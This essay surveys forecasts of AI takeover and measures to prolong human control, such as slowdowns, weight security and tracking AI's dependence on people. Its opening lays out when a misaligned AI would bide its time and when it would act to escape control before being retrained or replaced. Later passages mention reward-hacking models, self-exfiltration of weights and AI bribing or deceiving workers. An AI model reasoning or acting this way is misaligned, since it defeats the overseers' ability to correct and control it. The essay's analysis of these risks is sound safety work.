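A misaligned system usually has an incentive to wait. If it has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control today and a 50 percent chance next year, it should behave well for another year. But during that year, its developer might retrain or replace it, or a rival system might take what it wants. If it thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that at least one of these will happen, it should act now.

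Competition that speeds up the release of new models could push misaligned systems into acting early. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, about nine in ten would fail and reveal the danger while humans could still respond. But if ten systems each made an independent attempt, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Early failures would therefore help humans only if they used them to stop the remaining systems.

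### How long do forecasters think humans have?

Paul Christiano helped to invent the method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

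Christiano gives two main reasons. He expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, which would greatly speed up progress. He also thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face unfolded much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take control of everything. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He told his lecture audience that no model or set of past cases can supply such a number, so these estimates are personal judgements.

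Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. Unless companies slow down substantially, he expects misaligned AI systems to be in charge within a couple of years. His colleague Eli Lifland is very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* calls a loss of control during 2027 realistic but unlikely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear an AI takeover think it is more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

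Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he and Kokotajlo trace much of their disagreement to whether AI systems could improve themselves enormously by doing better research with the same chips. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They agree that even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

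These forecasts concern different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's figure of three years is for AI systems taking control, and Lee's figure of fifty is for AI systems no longer needing people. Both could be right if AI systems took control of people but still needed them for physical work.

Others expect human control to last. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that AI systems will remain subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. This assumes that developers can give a system the goals they intend, which Christiano doubts. The economist Robin Hanson relies on law instead, and thinks humans could live on income from their property if humans and AI systems accept the same laws. But as Mohseni's reply to Salib and Goldstein implies, those laws would protect humans only if someone with enough power enforced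 them.

In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (Shapira), the podcast host Prakash Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero. He argues that no single AI can take control of the future, because many competing parties are developing AI and someone has to pay for every data centre.

Needing money restrains an AI system that can't earn or steal enough of it, but a competitive market doesn't protect everyone in it. Mohseni points out that most American horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though farmers and hauliers competed with one another. Narayanan's argument gives more reason to doubt that one AI will rule alone than to expect humans to keep their power.

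### What could buy more time?

The most direct way to prolong human control is to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Goldstein proposes a cap on that growth. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. At the old seven-month pace, this would take about 43 months, giving humans nearly two more years. Nobody knows whether enforcement would fail at a working year, but the calculation gives a sense of how much time a broad slowdown could add. By contrast, the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay added only a few days.

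Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks a slowdown would need the agreement of fewer than ten people, including company heads and the leaders of a few countries. He told Reed that the company heads do not want to hear this. Having so few decision-makers makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but any one of them may be able to wreck it.

Christiano thinks developers should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) describes his concern that a company might build a very powerful model and delay its release for safety, only for someone to steal the model or the methods behind it, in which case the delay would achieve little. Better security would let a cautious company stop without losing its work to a less cautious one, though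 it would not slow AI down. It would also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights to an outside server.

Better measurement would give humans more warning. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access similar to that of employees, according to Mother Jones, but such access still depends on company policy. Mohseni wants people to track AI systems' dependence on humans as well as their capabilities. Cotra suggests doing this by mapping every step in the production of chips and electricity, counting the people needed at each one, and watching how quickly the total falls. A government that saw it falling from millions to thousands would know that strikes and refusals were losing their force, and could strengthen its other means of punishment before that force was gone.

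Governments could also keep people in a few essential jobs even after machines can do them. For example, a rule that workers must approve each shipment of new chips would preserve some human leverage for as long as it held. The rule would raise costs, so a country that ignored it would gain an advantage. An AI system might also bribe or deceive the workers. The rule would work best if all the main chip-producing countries adopted it and the workers could inspect what they were approving.

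Mohseni also recommends that, while humans can still halt development, they build devices that would hold AI systems to future terms. One candidate is chips that need permission from several states to keep running. A device agreed on now would reflect the leverage humans have today rather than whatever they have left later. But it would still have to withstand a system that might eventually be much better than the device's designers at finding flaws.

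The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* explains Cotra's term "crunch time", a possibly short period when AI is powerful enough to speed up research greatly but not yet beyond human control. Developers could use some of that research capacity to improve alignment, security and monitoring. If AI did the equivalent of ten years' safety research in one, even a short slowdown would achieve much more than it would today. Humans would still need to check the results, and they would be relying on systems that might have reasons to mislead them.
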